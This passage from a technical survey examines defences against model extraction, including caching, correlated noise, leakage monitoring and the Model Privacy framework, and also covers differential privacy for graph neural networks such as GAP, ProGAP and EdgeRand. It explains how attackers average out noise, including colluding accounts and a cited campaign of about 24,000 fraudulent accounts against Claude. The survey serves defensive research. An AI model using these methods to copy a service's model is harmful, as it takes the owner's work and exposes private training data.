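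They tested the attack on logistic regressions and small neural networks trained on four datasets with between 5 and 112 features. As a defence, the service used either rounding to two decimals or BDPL, the layer that flips labels near the decision boundary. The fidelity of the copies stayed above 80% on all four datasets, close to the results without a defence. A related paper with several of the same authors, *Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack on Regression Models with High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism*, reports that fidelity against logistic regressions protected by BDPL rose from between 61% and 67% after 1,000 queries to 88% on all three datasets after 20,000.

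These results are less damaging to BDPL than they seem. Yan and colleagues set its privacy budget to ε = 1, so it flipped only 16% of the labels near the boundary, compared with 46.5% in most of the original experiments. Their description of the layer also omits its cache, and they probably attacked a version without one.

### What a stored answer repairs

Caching the first answer to each query stops an attacker from averaging exact repetitions. A service can get the same effect without storing answers by computing the noise from the query and a secret seed. *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) uses this approach to defend image classifiers. The distortion of each answer depends only on the image and on hidden models that never change, so repeating a query reveals nothing new. The drawback is that errors become permanent. If the payments firm's service wrongly flags an account, it will flag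 that account every time the bank asks.

Near-copies of a query get past any such cache, as they do with BDPL. *QUEEN* (2024) and *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) both describe attacks that average the answers to several altered versions of an image. For a linear model, the queries don't need to be similar, because every answer carries information about the same few coefficients. Fitting the model by least squares to noisy answers for 30,000 different accounts gives roughly the same precision as repeating three queries 10,000 times each.

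Colluding accounts can also average out the noise if the firm keeps a separate cache for each customer, because accounts that send the same query then receive independent noise. Ullah and Khojasteh cite a campaign against Anthropic's Claude that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. The average of 24,000 independent answers has about 1/155 of the error of a single answer. A single cache for all customers prevents this averaging, but the accounts can still pool their answers to different queries.

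Repetition is much less useful against deep networks, which have too many parameters for a few precise answers to determine. *CREDIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) kept the total number of queries fixed and varied how often the attacker repeated each one. The copy's accuracy fell from 73.0% with no repeats to 51.3% with each query sent twice and 17.2% with each sent ten times, because the loss of variety far outweighed the benefit of cleaner answers.

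That result makes repetition a poor strategy for this attacker, but it doesn't show that the noise protected the model, because the best copy came from one noisy answer per input. Training on many different inputs can average out noise, since the network fits one function to all of them. Shen and colleagues use their noise to help an owner prove that a suspicious model is a copy, so it does not have to prevent the copying.

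### Noise that grows as queries accumulate

Yan and colleagues' defence, monitoring-based differential privacy, estimates how much the answers have already revealed and adds more noise as that estimate rises. It can set the budget for BDPL or any other mechanism that adds noise to answers.

The monitor joins each query and its answer into one record u and estimates the new information in it as

I_u = PCC(D, u) · I_D − PCC(Q, u) · I_Q.

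Here D is the training data and Q contains the earlier queries and answers. PCC is the Pearson correlation between u and the records in each set, and I_D and I_Q measure the information in each set by its entropy. The first term is large if the query resembles the training data, and the second subtracts what earlier queries have covered. The monitor adds up these amounts within each class, divides the sum by the total information in the class, and weights the classes by their frequency.

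In one test on a spam filter with 46 features, Yan and colleagues set the alarm at 60% extraction. Their monitor's estimate reached this level after 17 repetitions of 47 queries (799 in total), when the copy's actual fidelity was 69.9%, so the estimate was about 9 points too low. An older monitor, which fits decision trees to the queries, took 36 repetitions, and by then fidelity was 89.9%.

Correlation with the training data only indirectly measures what an answer reveals about the model. Using it to set the amount of noise also creates a privacy problem, because the noise level then depends on the private records. An attacker might learn something about those records from the noise level, and a DP guarantee for them would have to account for this leak.

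The owner chooses a total budget ε and a leakage threshold L_t. If the estimated leakage so far is L_i, the next answer receives the budget

ε_i = √(p · (L_t − L_i)).

This budget falls slowly at first and then steeply, reaching zero at the threshold. To find p, Yan and colleagues require the area under the curve to equal the total budget:

∫₀^{L_t} √(p · (L_t − L)) dL = (2/3) · √p · L_t^(3/2) = ε.

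Solving for p gives p = 9ε² / (4L_t³). With L_t = 10 and ε = 20/3, for example, p is 0.1, and an answer gets a budget of 1 at the start, 0.71 when the leakage is 5 and 0.32 when it is 9.

The derivation has a gap. It integrates over leakage, but the service spends its privacy budget per query, so the two totals match only if each query adds about one unit of leakage. At 0.01 units per query, the service would answer about 1,000 queries before reaching the threshold and spend roughly 100 times the intended budget.

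The published algorithm avoids this by recalculating p from the remaining budget before every answer. While the leakage is still near zero, each answer takes 1.5/L_t of what is left, which is 15% in the example. After 20 answers, only 0.26 of the original 6.67 remains, and the next answer gets 0.04. At this budget, BDPL would keep the true label of a query near the boundary only 57% of the time. This fraction of the budget also depends on the unit of leakage, so measuring entropy in different units would change the noise.

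With a finite total budget, the service must eventually stop answering or return nearly random answers. The owner also has to decide whether to give each account its own budget, which lets colluding accounts combine their allowances, or to have all accounts share one, which lets a single heavy user use it up for everyone. Yan and colleagues leave collusion to future work and suggest addressing it through the design of the service.

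In their experiments, the defence held extraction accuracy between 50% and 60%, where guessing would give 50%. After 20,000 queries, the protected service was about 84% to 96% accurate, with higher accuracy at larger total budgets and leakage thresholds. These results are hard to reconcile if the defence is meant to work against extraction in general. An attacker who trained an ordinary classifier on thousands of varied answers, at least 84% of them correct, should get a copy far better than guessing. Extraction accuracy was probably low because the attack used its queries on repetitions.

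Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the defence mainly slows extraction, by requiring far more queries than normal, and does not eliminate it. The defence also performs worse for models with many features.

### A Gaussian mechanism for regression models

*Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* proposes another way to vary the noise, for linear and logistic regression only. The service collects queries from all users and randomly divides them into groups of n + 1, filling incomplete groups with random queries. For each group, it calculates a separate privacy budget for every feature and for the output. It then adds Gaussian noise to each query before running the model, and adds noise again to the answer.

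The budgets must add up to a total that the owner sets and allow enough noise to distort each coefficient by a chosen factor between 1 and an upper limit ρ. Among the budgets that meet both conditions, a search algorithm looks for the most equal ones, which minimise the total noise. The paper's formula distorts the most important feature's coefficient least, but its worked example distorts that coefficient most.

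The stated DP guarantee adds up the per-feature budgets within one noise vector but not across successive answers. With the default budget of 1 per feature, a single answer from a model with 22 features already has a total budget of 22, which is too large to guarantee much privacy.

On three logistic regressions, the defence kept fidelity at about 50% however many queries the attacker sent, and the service remained about 86% accurate. Raising the budget to 20 per feature increased fidelity to between 55% and 63%. On three linear regressions, the copy's mean squared error was above 15, compared with less than 1 without the defence.

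These figures raise the same doubt as the monitoring results. An attacker can still average out noise whose size varies from group to group, as long as the noise is independent and centred on zero. In the linear experiments, the protected service's own mean squared error was at most about 0.45, on a dataset with 529 features. For a model fitted to 20,000 such answers, the standard least-squares formula gives an error of about 0.45 × 530 / 20,000, or 0.012. The attack in the paper instead solved a system of equations, which can greatly magnify small errors in the answers.

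Searching for the best budgets takes a lot of computation when a model has many features. According to the paper, the defence is also difficult to extend to other kinds of models.

### Comparing the losses of customers and attackers

A defence is useful only if it harms the copy more than the service. To compare the two, Xian and colleagues define the server's utility as one minus the average error of its answers, and the adversary's utility as one minus the average error of the copy, both measured against the model without noise. For labels, the server's utility is the share of correct answers that customers receive, and the adversary's is the copy's fidelity. Each pairing of a defence with an attack gives a point on a plot of the two utilities, and the set of points is called the adversary-benignity curve. Customers and attackers lose equally on the diagonal, and the owner wants points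 where the server's utility is higher than the adversary's.

Xian and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier whose scores the service distorts with a sine wave. When the queries were spread evenly on both sides of the boundary, customers got the right label 86% of the time and the copy reached 92% fidelity, because the wrong labels were symmetric and largely cancelled during training. In a second case, most of the queries lay on one side and the distortion pushed labels towards the rarer class. Customers got the right label 98% of the time, but fidelity was slightly lower, at 90%, because the errors all favoured the rarer class and so didn't cancel.

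The framework also describes extraction as a game:

min over queries, max over defences, min over copies, of the copy's expected error.

In Xian and colleagues' game, the attacker chooses queries in anticipation of the defence, the owner chooses the most harmful distortion from a list, and the attacker trains the best copy on the resulting answers. In an experiment on distinguishing handwritten 2s from 8s, nearly all points favoured the attacker. The researchers expected this because the game lets the attacker plan for the owner's response. In a simulation with a linear classifier, the algorithm eventually chose the sine wave with the largest amplitude on the list. The game didn't penalise the owner for ruining the service, so a usable version would need a limit on customers' losses.

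### The "Model Privacy" framework

Wang, Yang and Ding (2025), in *Model Privacy*, add such a limit and study how quickly a copy improves as queries accumulate. They concentrate on models that return numbers. An attack consists of a rule for choosing queries and an algorithm for learning from the answers. The framework measures a defence in two ways:

- The utility loss is the average squared difference between the service's answers and the model's true outputs.
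- The privacy level is the copy's expected squared error after n queries, for the best attack in a given class and the hardest model to copy. It has no connection with the privacy budget ε of differential privacy.

A fair comparison finds which defence gives the highest privacy level for the same utility loss. Wang and colleagues also compare the cost of stealing a model with the cost of building one from original data. They call a defence potent if the ratio of stealing cost to building cost grows without limit as the attacker demands a more exact copy. Independent noise as large as the natural noise in real data does not meet this standard, because it leaves each query as informative as an original observation. Stealing therefore remains worthwhile whenever queries are cheaper than original observations.

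### Copying with nearest neighbours

The difference between independent and dependent noise is easiest to see for an attacker who uses k-nearest neighbours. To predict a new account's score, the attacker averages the answers for the k most similar accounts it queried. Suppose accounts have two features between 0 and 1, and two accounts' scores never differ by more than the distance between the accounts. The firm accepts a utility loss of 0.04, which means a typical error of 0.2 per answer, and the attacker sends 10,000 random queries.

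With independent noise, the copy's squared error has two parts. The first comes from the noise, and averaging k answers reduces it to 0.04/k. The second comes from differences between the new account and its k nearest accounts. These occupy about k/10,000 of the square of possible accounts, so they lie within roughly √(k/10,000) of the new one, which adds a squared error of about k/10,000. A larger k reduces the first part and increases the second. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which happens when k² = 0.04 × 10,000, so k = 20 and each part is 0.002. With a million queries, the best k is 200 and each part falls to 0.0002.

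Now suppose the firm adds the same constant, 0.2, to every answer. The utility loss is still 0.04, but all the neighbours' answers are too high by 0.2, and so is their average. Changing k or making more queries doesn't remove this error, so the copy's squared error stays near 0.04.

Wang and colleagues prove that, for d features and a utility loss of U, the privacy level is proportional to (U/n)^(2/(d+2)) with independent noise and to U with constant noise. Without a defence, it is at most proportional to n^(−2/d). They also prove that no defence with the same utility loss can raise the privacy level above the order of U against this kind of attacker, so constant noise is the best possible by this measure.

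Adding the same constant to every score is a much weaker defence in practice. An attacker who knows the true score of a single account can work out the constant and subtract it from the whole copy. The constant also leaves the ranking of accounts unchanged, so an attacker can still find the riskiest accounts without removing it. Honest customers can no longer rely on averages over many accounts, because every score is wrong in the same direction.

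### Noise correlated across queries

Between independent and constant noise lies noise that is partly shared. If any two answers have a correlation of c and each has a noise variance of σ², the average of r answers has a variance of

σ² · (c + (1 − c)/r).

The second term shrinks toward zero as r grows, but the first does not. With c = 0.25, the typical error of the average never falls below half that of a single answer. Caching is the extreme case, in which the noise in repeated answers to the same query has a correlation of 1.

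Wang and colleagues study long-range dependent noise, in which the correlation between two answers that are k places apart falls like k^(−γ), with γ between 0 and 1. The average of 10,000 such answers is only about three times as precise as one answer when γ = 0.25, compared with 100 times for independent noise. Their theorem covers an attacker who sends random queries and uses any learning algorithm. For functions like the score in the previous example, it gives a privacy level proportional to

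(σ²/n)^(2/(d+2)) + σ² · n^(−γ).

The first term is the result for independent noise, and the second comes from the correlation. The table applies the results to the example with two features and a utility loss of 0.04. It sets all unknown constants to 1, so only the comparison between rows and columns is meaningful.

| Defence | Squared error after 10,000 queries | Squared error after 1,000,000 queries |
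|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Independent noise | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| Long-range dependent noise, γ = 0.25 | 0.006 | 0.0015 |
| Constant noise, nearest-neighbour attacker | 0.04 | 0.04 |

With long-range dependent noise, the attacker's copy still improves, but more slowly. The noise is potent in Wang and colleagues' sense only if γ is below 2/(d + 2), where d is the number of features, so a model with more features needs more strongly correlated noise.

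The firm can correlate the noise more effectively if it receives all the queries at once, because it can then give similar accounts similar errors. Those are the errors an attacker would most want to average out. A service that answers each query immediately can only correlate the noise in order of arrival, which may let the attacker learn faster.

### Noise designed for a particular attack

Errors added to answers can do more damage to the copy if the owner knows how the attacker learns. Wang and colleagues' Order Disguise defence targets an attacker who fits a polynomial and uses a statistical criterion to choose its degree. The defence adds errors that look like a high-degree polynomial, so the attacker chooses too high a degree and the copy makes large mistakes on new inputs. Wang and colleagues prove that the ratio of the copy's error to the customers' error can grow without limit as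 the number of queries increases.

In a simulation with a quadratic model, 20 queries were enough for a perfect copy when there was no defence. Order Disguise was the only one of five defences that harmed the copy more than the answers. But it needs the whole set of queries before it can calculate the errors, and its effect depends on the attacker's choice of algorithm. An attacker who knew that the model was quadratic could get around the defence by fitting a quadratic.

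Wang and colleagues also tested a classifier that detects toxic comments, trained on about 160,000 sentences. Without a defence, 1,000 queries produced a copy with 85% accuracy. If a query and a human label each cost one cent, the attacker would pay $10 to copy a model whose training labels cost more than $1,000. Randomly shuffling the class probabilities in some answers, a form of independent noise, hardly hindered the attack.

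Their own defence, Misleading Shift, finds the most common class among the queries and raises its probability in every answer. The copy then assigned nearly every comment to that class, missing most toxic comments, so its F1 score was close to zero. However, the shift preserves the order of comments from least to most toxic, so an attacker with some correctly labelled examples should be able to repair much of the damage by choosing a new cut-off. The defence would also suit the payments firm badly, because most accounts are legitimate and the shift would make fraudulent ones look safer to paying customers.

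Ullah and Khojasteh's defence distorts the probabilities without changing which class is most likely, so it introduces no wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the fidelity of a copy trained on these probabilities from 83% to 52%. But it doesn't hinder an attacker who trains only on the labels, because the defence leaves those unchanged.

Ullah and Khojasteh then tested removing this protection of the labels for a random 10% of inputs, fixing the choice for each input so that repeated queries could not reveal it. The service's accuracy fell by 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.4 points on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Copies trained on the labels lost 8.5 points on both. Errors that stayed the same for each input did persist through training, but the service lost almost one point of accuracy for each point the copies lost. They regard a one-for-one exchange as no better than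 deploying a worse model.

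## Choosing what to protect in a graph: edges, nodes or whole graphs

An owner who wants differential privacy for a graph neural network (GNN) has to decide whether to protect edges, nodes or whole graphs, and whether the guarantee should cover only the trained weights or the answers as well. Neither decision arises when the records are separate. Both affect how much noise the model needs, and a poor choice can leave the payments firm's edges exposed even when ε is small.

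### Why a graph is not a list of separate records

Suppose account C closes in the earlier example with five accounts, A to E. After one layer, A's value falls from 4 to 3 and D's from 4.67 to 4. After two layers, B and E also change because their neighbours have changed, so removing one account has altered the result for every other account. If every node has at most 100 neighbours, one node can affect up to 100 others after one layer and up to 10,000 after two.

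DP-SGD assumes that a record affects only its own gradient. Sajadmanesh, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2022), in *GAP*, point out that a GNN's training error does not split into parts that each depend on one record. Even in a one-layer GNN, the gradient for an account depends on its neighbours' features. Removing an account with D neighbours removes its own clipped gradient, which has length up to C, and can change each neighbour's clipped gradient by up to 2C. The sum of the gradients can therefore change by up to (2D + 1)C instead of C, or 201 times as much when D = 100.

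Random batches also help less. If each account enters a batch with probability 1%, an account with 100 neighbours affects every training step whose batch includes it or any neighbour, which is 64% of steps.

Xiang, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Preserving Node-level Privacy in Graph Neural Networks*, added one node to a random graph of 100 nodes and measured how much the gradient changed as they varied the number of the new node's outgoing edges. The gradient changed more when the node had more outgoing edges.

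### What counts as a record

Under edge-level DP, two graphs are neighbours if they differ in one edge. The guarantee hides whether A ever paid B, but not the accounts' features or labels. Sajadmanesh and colleagues consider edge-level DP suitable only if that information is public or harmless. The payments firm's training labels show which accounts were confirmed fraud cases, so edge-level DP would leave one of the firm's secrets unprotected. It also protects an account's edges much less as a group than individually. At ε = 0.1 per edge, the basic bound for 500 edges is ε = 50.

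Node-level DP hides an account together with its features, label and all its edges. Xiang and colleagues distinguish two meanings of this guarantee, using Twitter as an example. It could hide whether a person has an account at all, or only whether the company used an existing account for training. Removing a person changes the lists of whom other people follow only under the first meaning. Xiang and colleagues choose the second because it is more practical and allows more accurate models.

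In *Differentially Private Decoupled Graph Convolutions for Multigranular Topology Protection*, Chien, Chen and colleagues (2023) define a level of protection between edges and nodes. Their definition uses the adjacency matrix, a table of zeros and ones that records which nodes link to which. Two graphs are k-neighbour-level adjacent if they differ in one node's features, its label, and k entries in each of that node's row and column of the matrix. With a small k, a firm could protect an account's data fully but only a few of its links at a time.

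Graph-level DP treats a whole graph as one record. It suits a model trained on many separate graphs, such as one per molecule or per patient. Ordinary DP-SGD works in this case because each graph produces its own gradient. If a firm has only one graph, the guarantee would require nearly the same output whatever the graph contained, so the model could learn almost nothing.

All these definitions require trusting the server with the true data, but local DP does not. Sajadmanesh (2023), in *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning on Graphs*, describes a version in which each user adds noise to their own features and label before sending them. This version does not protect the edges, because the server knows them.

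| Protected record | What the guarantee hides | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Edge | Whether one account paid another | Features, labels and large groups of edges |
| Node and k links | An account's features and label, and k of its links | Larger changes in its links |
| Node | An account's features, label and edges | Patterns shared by many accounts |
| Whole graph | Everything in one graph out of many | Patterns shared by many graphs |
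| A user's features and label (local DP) | That data, even from the server | The edges |

### How much noise an edge or a node needs

Suppose every node u has a feature vector x_u of length 1, and each node v adds up the vectors of the nodes with edges pointing to it:

s_v = Σ x_u, over all edges u → v.

Deleting the edge u → v removes x_u from s_v and changes no other sum. The change has length 1, so the sensitivity for one directed edge is Δ₂ = 1. An undirected edge counts in both directions, so deleting it changes two sums and the sensitivity is √2.

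A node with at most D outgoing edges contributes to at most D sums. Removing it changes each by a vector of length 1, so the total change is at most

√(1² + 1² + … + 1²) = √D.

With D = 100, hiding a node takes ten times as much noise as hiding an edge. If privacy is defined by replacing a node's data instead of removing the node, each of the D sums can change by up to 2, because the new vector may point in the direction opposite to the old one. Chien and colleagues therefore use a sensitivity of 2√D.

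Sajadmanesh and colleagues give the edge-level budget for K rounds of noisy sums as

ε = K / (2σ²) + √(2K · ln(1/δ)) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each number. For one round with ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001, σ is 5.35. The table shows what this means for vectors of 16 numbers, the size used in their experiments.

| Change to the graph | Sensitivity | σ | Typical length of the noise vector |
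|---|---|---|---|
| One directed edge | 1 | 5.35 | 21 |
| One undirected edge | 1.41 | 7.6 | 30 |
| One node removed, D = 100 | 10 | 53.5 | 214 |
| One node replaced, D = 100 | 20 | 107 | 428 |

An account with ten incoming edges has a true sum of length 10 at most, so even edge-level noise is much larger than the sum. With 200 incoming edges, the sum can be as long as 200, which stands out clearly from edge-level noise but not from node-level noise. Private GNNs therefore work best on dense graphs.

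The features alone can require this much noise, because changing one account's features changes up to D sums even if every edge is public. Chien and colleagues avoid this with a design called DPDGC, which processes an account's list of edges and its features in separate parts of the network. The features never enter a neighbour's sum, and the noise no longer depends on the largest number of edges a node has.

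### Randomising the edges: EdgeRand and LapGraph

The simplest way to protect edges is to add noise to the graph itself before training. *LinkTeller* (2021) describes two methods, EdgeRand and LapGraph. EdgeRand applies randomised response to every pair of nodes. It selects each entry of the adjacency matrix with probability s and replaces it with a random 0 or 1, which flips the entry with probability s/2. For a budget of ε, the flip probability is

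s/2 = 1 / (e^ε + 1).

Suppose the firm has 10,000 accounts, 50,000 undirected edges and a budget of ε = 5. The flip probability is 0.67%, so EdgeRand keeps about 49,665 of the true edges. But 49,945,000 pairs of accounts have no edge, and flipping 0.67% of them creates about 334,000 false ones. Only 13% of the edges in the noisy graph are real. At ε = 1, there would be about 13.4 million false edges, and the graph might no longer fit in memory. False edges outnumber true ones until ε reaches about 6.9.

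LapGraph keeps the number of edges roughly constant. It uses a small part of the privacy budget for a noisy count of the edges, adds Laplace noise to every entry of the matrix and keeps that many of the largest entries. This solves the memory problem but not the loss of information. In the same example, if the count uses a negligible share of the budget, LapGraph keeps only about 6,500 of the 50,000 true edges and fills the other places with false ones, so again 13% of the edges are real.

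*LinkTeller* proves that if an attacker knows only the graph's density, the fraction of the pairs they identify as edges that are real is at most e^ε times that density. The graph here has a density of 0.1%, so the limit at ε = 5 is 14.8%. An attacker who already suspects a particular edge can become much more certain of it. If they thought the edge 50% likely, seeing it in EdgeRand's noisy graph raises the probability to 99.3%.

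The false edges can make the graph useless to the model. Sajadmanesh and Gatica-Perez (2023) tested an improved version of EdgeRand at ε = 1 on five datasets. It was at most 1.6 points more accurate than an ordinary network that ignored the edges, and on one dataset it was slightly less accurate.

### Adding noise to the sums: GAP and ProGAP

GAP leaves the edges as they are and adds noise to the sums:

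1. An ordinary network, the encoder, learns to compress each node's features to a short vector without using any edges.
2. The algorithm scales each vector to length 1, sums the vectors of each node's neighbours and adds Gaussian noise to the sums.
3. It scales the noisy sums to length 1 and repeats the second step on them, up to K rounds in total.
4. It stores all the noisy sums and trains a classifier on them without reading the edges again.

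GAP uses sums because an average also depends on the number of neighbours, which is itself private. It stores the noisy sums and reuses them throughout training, which keeps ε much smaller. If a two-layer model computed fresh noisy sums in each of 100 training passes, it would release 200 sets instead of two, and ε would be roughly ten times as large.

For node-level DP, the owner also has to limit each node to D outgoing edges. The encoder and classifier both learn from private features and labels, so the owner has to train them with DP-SGD.

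GAP's encoder cannot learn from the graph, which limits its accuracy. ProGAP, by Sajadmanesh and Gatica-Perez, trains in stages, the first of which ignores the edges. Each later stage sums the vectors that the previous stage learned, adds noise, stores the result and trains a slightly deeper model on it.

The comparison used five datasets. Facebook contains friendships between students at one university, and FB-100 covers 100 universities. In both, the task is to predict a student's class year. Reddit links posts that the same user commented on, Amazon links products that customers buy together, and WeNet links students' meals by location and Wi-Fi readings. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

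| Method | Protected record | ε | Facebook | Reddit | Amazon | FB-100 | WeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GNN (GraphSAGE) | None | – | 84.7 | 99.4 | 93.2 | 74.0 | 71.6 |
| Network without edges | Edge | 0 | 50.8 | 82.5 | 71.1 | 34.9 | 51.5 |
| EdgeRand | Edge | 1 | 50.2 | 82.8 | 72.7 | 34.9 | 52.1 |
| GAP | Edge | 1 | 69.4 | 97.5 | 78.8 | 46.5 | 62.4 |
| ProGAP | Edge | 1 | 77.2 | 97.8 | 84.2 | 56.9 | 68.8 |
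| Network without edges, DP training | Node | 8 | 50.2 | 81.5 | 73.6 | 34.5 | 50.8 |
| Node-level DP-SGD (weights only) | Node | 8 | 62.6 | 95.6 | 78.5 | 46.5 | 54.2 |
| GAP | Node | 8 | 63.9 | 93.9 | 77.6 | 43.0 | 58.2 |
| ProGAP | Node | 8 | 69.3 | 94.0 | 79.1 | 48.5 | 61.0 |

Edge-level protection with ProGAP lowers accuracy by 1.6 points on Reddit but by 17.1 on FB-100. The features of a Reddit post already contain most of the information required for the prediction, while predicting a student's class year on FB-100 depends heavily on friendships. Node-level protection lowers accuracy further, even with a privacy budget eight times as large. The formal guarantee at ε = 8 is also very weak, although Sajadmanesh and colleagues' membership inference attack on GAP did little better than guessing even at ε = 16.

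More rounds let a node use information from more distant neighbours but add more noise, so shallow models tend to work better when the privacy budget is small.

### Adapting DP-SGD to nodes

Daigavane and colleagues extended DP-SGD to node-level privacy by limiting the number of neighbours and adding enough noise to cover all the gradients that one node can affect. According to Sajadmanesh and colleagues, the method works only for one-layer GNNs and protects only the weights. Xiang and colleagues report that the published results needed an ε of at least 15, and sometimes 30, for acceptable accuracy. The later results in the table above are better, but the methods that produced them still don't protect the model's answers.

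That protection would have greatly reduced accuracy. Sajadmanesh and colleagues added noise to the sums at prediction time and counted it towards the same total of ε = 8. Accuracy was 37.2% on Facebook, 60.5% on Reddit and 27.5% on Amazon, all far below a private network that ignored the edges. These figures are 25 to 51 percentage points below the weights-only results. The two sets of results come from separate papers with somewhat different settings, but differences in tuning are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

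Limiting the number of edges per node can also mean that removing one node changes an edge between two others. Suppose the limit is 100 and an account has paid 101 others, so the algorithm randomly drops one edge. If one of those 101 accounts is removed, the algorithm no longer has to drop any, and an edge to another of them may reappear. Xiang and colleagues warn that the privacy analysis must account for the step that drops edges.

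Their own method, HeterPoisson, has no fixed limit. It picks central nodes at random, builds a small sub-graph around each and treats that sub-graph as one example for clipping. A neighbour with d outgoing edges joins a sub-graph with probability M/d, where the owner chooses M. An account that has paid 500 others could therefore join ten times as many sub-graphs as one that has paid 50, but it is a tenth as likely to join each one. HeterPoisson also blanks out any central node that appears in another node's sub-graph, which reduces the noise the method needs.

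At ε = 2, one GNN design trained this way scored between 65.3% and 82.1% on five datasets. These scores are not comparable with those in the table because the researchers prepared the data differently. The method assumes the graph does not change during training.

### Noisy labels for a public graph: PrivGNN

PrivGNN adapts PATE to graphs. PATE splits the private data among many teachers, which would remove most of a graph's edges. If the nodes were split randomly into 250 parts, each edge would have about a 1 in 250 chance of having both ends in the same part, so only about 200 of the firm's 50,000 edges would remain.

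*Releasing Graph Neural Networks with Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Olatunji, Funke and Khosla, 2022) avoids the split. It assumes that the owner also has a public graph without labels. For each of a few public nodes, the algorithm draws a random sample of private nodes and keeps the K whose features are most similar to the public node's. It trains a teacher GNN on these K nodes and the edges between them, adds Laplace noise to the teacher's class probabilities for the public node, and labels that node with the class that has the highest noisy value. The algorithm then trains a student GNN on the public graph and these labels, and the owner releases only the student.

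As in DP-SGD, the random sample reduces the privacy loss. If each private node is included with probability 10%, releasing a label that would otherwise have a privacy loss of ε = 1 has a loss of about 0.16. Olatunji and colleagues report that, with ε below 10, accuracy is close to that of a non-private version.

The PrivGNN paper also describes its method as robust to model stealing. This can only mean that a stolen student model reveals little about the private graph, since the guarantee allows the owner to publish the student's weights. The method's main limitation is that it needs a public graph that resembles the private one. A payments firm, for example, would struggle to find a public network of real transactions.

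### Protection in training and protection at inference

A DP guarantee for the weights does not cover the true edges that a transductive service reads again for every query.

The designs differ in what the server reads when a query arrives:

| Design | What the server reads | What the guarantee covers in the answers |
|---|---|---|
| EdgeRand, LapGraph | The stored noisy graph | Every edge |
| GAP, ProGAP (edge level) | Stored noisy sums | Every edge |
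| GAP, ProGAP (node level) | Stored noisy sums | Nodes other than the one in the query |
| DPDGC | DP-trained weights and the queried node's own data | Nodes other than the one in the query |
| Node-level DP-SGD | True edges and features | Nothing |
| HeterPoisson | Edges and features of nodes outside the training set | Training nodes only |
| PrivGNN | The public graph | Every node in the private graph |
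| Local DP | Noisy features and true edges | Features and labels, but not edges |

For the designs that store noisy data, the number of queries does not affect the privacy guarantee. *LinkTeller* proves this for EdgeRand and LapGraph, provided the server uses the same noisy graph for training and for answers. The procedure in *LinkTeller* meets this condition, so the guarantee covers the answers as well as the weights. Chien and colleagues write that methods of this kind protect only the weights, but that would be true of a server that trained on the noisy graph and then answered from the original one.

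When HeterPoisson classifies a new account, it protects the training nodes by combining data only from other accounts outside the training set. The payments firm therefore could not use links to its confirmed fraud cases, which may be its most useful evidence. Edges between the remaining accounts can still affect the model's answers, with no noise added.

GAP can also handle new graphs by computing noisy sums for each one. Its proof assumes that the new graph shares no nodes or edges with the training graph. If a bank's new account joins the firm's stored graph, that assumption fails, and the server must either reuse stored noisy values or use more of the privacy budget.

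Stored noisy sums also go out of date. Suppose the payments firm recomputes one round of sums every night with σ = 5.35, which gives ε = 1 each time. For an edge that exists all year, GAP's formula with K = 365 gives a total ε of about 25. The firm has to choose between using old data, adding more noise and accepting a much weaker guarantee.

### The dispute over private embeddings

Xiang and colleagues claim that methods based on private node embeddings have a fundamental flaw. Their main target is a method published at USENIX Security in 2023, apparently the node-level version of GAP by Sajadmanesh and colleagues. Xiang and colleagues report errors in its privacy analysis and prove that no method of this kind can combine strong privacy with acceptable accuracy.

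If a node-level guarantee covers the complete table of embeddings, replacing an account's data can barely change that account's own row. If δ is negligible and an account is equally likely to be fraudulent or legitimate, a classifier that reads only this row can be at most 73% accurate at ε = 1 and 52.5% at ε = 0.1, the same limits as for membership inference.

Chien and colleagues avoid this limit by weakening the guarantee. Under their definition, Graph Differential Privacy, the weights and the answer about node v must protect every node except v. Using this definition, they prove a bound for GAP's noisy sums that leaves out the row of the node whose data changes. The bound requires twice as much noise as the original node-level analysis because they consider replacing a node instead of removing it.

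They justify the exception by arguing that people who ask for a prediction about themselves already know their own data. This doesn't fit the payments firm, where a bank asks about someone else's account. The guarantee leaves out the account holder, who has the most to lose from the answer. Edge-level GAP has no such exception, so it still hides each individual payment link of the queried account.

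### Measuring privacy when nodes differ

In *Bayesian Membership Privacy for Graph Neural Networks*, Yıldırım and Khosla (2026) question whether worst-case node-level DP is the right standard for graphs. They point out that it assumes an attacker who knows everything except one node's data. In a graph, that knowledge may already reveal whether the node was in the training set. For example, if the owner selects training accounts by following payments from a few starting points, well-connected accounts are more likely to be included.

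Their alternative, Bayesian membership privacy, takes these starting probabilities into account. If γ is the probability that a node was in the training set before the attacker sees the model, and π is the probability afterwards, the definition requires

e^−ε_L ≤ π / (1 − π) ≤ e^ε_R.

The two limits can differ because learning that someone was in the data is often more harmful than learning that they were not.

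Suppose the model's output multiplies the odds of membership by 1.65 for two accounts. If their starting probabilities of membership were 60% and 5%, they rise to 71% and 8%. An average attack accuracy would not show this difference. Under this definition, ε_R also has a minimum that noise cannot remove. For the first account, the minimum is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, even if the output gives no information about membership.

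Yıldırım and Khosla also argue that the success of membership attacks cannot yet support formal conclusions about a GNN's DP guarantee. For independent records, members and non-members come from the same distribution, so an attack can succeed only by exploiting what the model learned. In a graph, members may have more neighbours than non-members, and an attack could succeed by exploiting that difference instead. In the transductive setting, every node is in the graph during training and only some have labels, so the meaning of "member" is itself unclear. Their definition is a way to measure leaks from a model, but an owner would still need one of the earlier designs to reduce them.

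## What a graph neural network's responses still reveal

Differential privacy can hide sensitive information in a GNN's answers only if the guarantee counts that information as part of a record and covers the answers as well as the trained weights. Facts about the graph as a whole can still be learned under both edge-level and node-level DP, because a model that couldn't learn them would be useless.

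| Sensitive information | How answers reveal it | What limits the leak | What does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| An edge | Linked nodes get similar answers, and a change to one affects the other | Edge-level or node-level DP that covers the answers | DP for the weights, if the server reads the true edges |
| Membership of a node | The model often fits its training nodes better than others | Node-level DP | Edge-level DP |
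| A node's attributes | Answers combine the features of a node and its neighbours | Local DP, or node-level DP that covers the answers (except for the queried node) | Edge-level DP |
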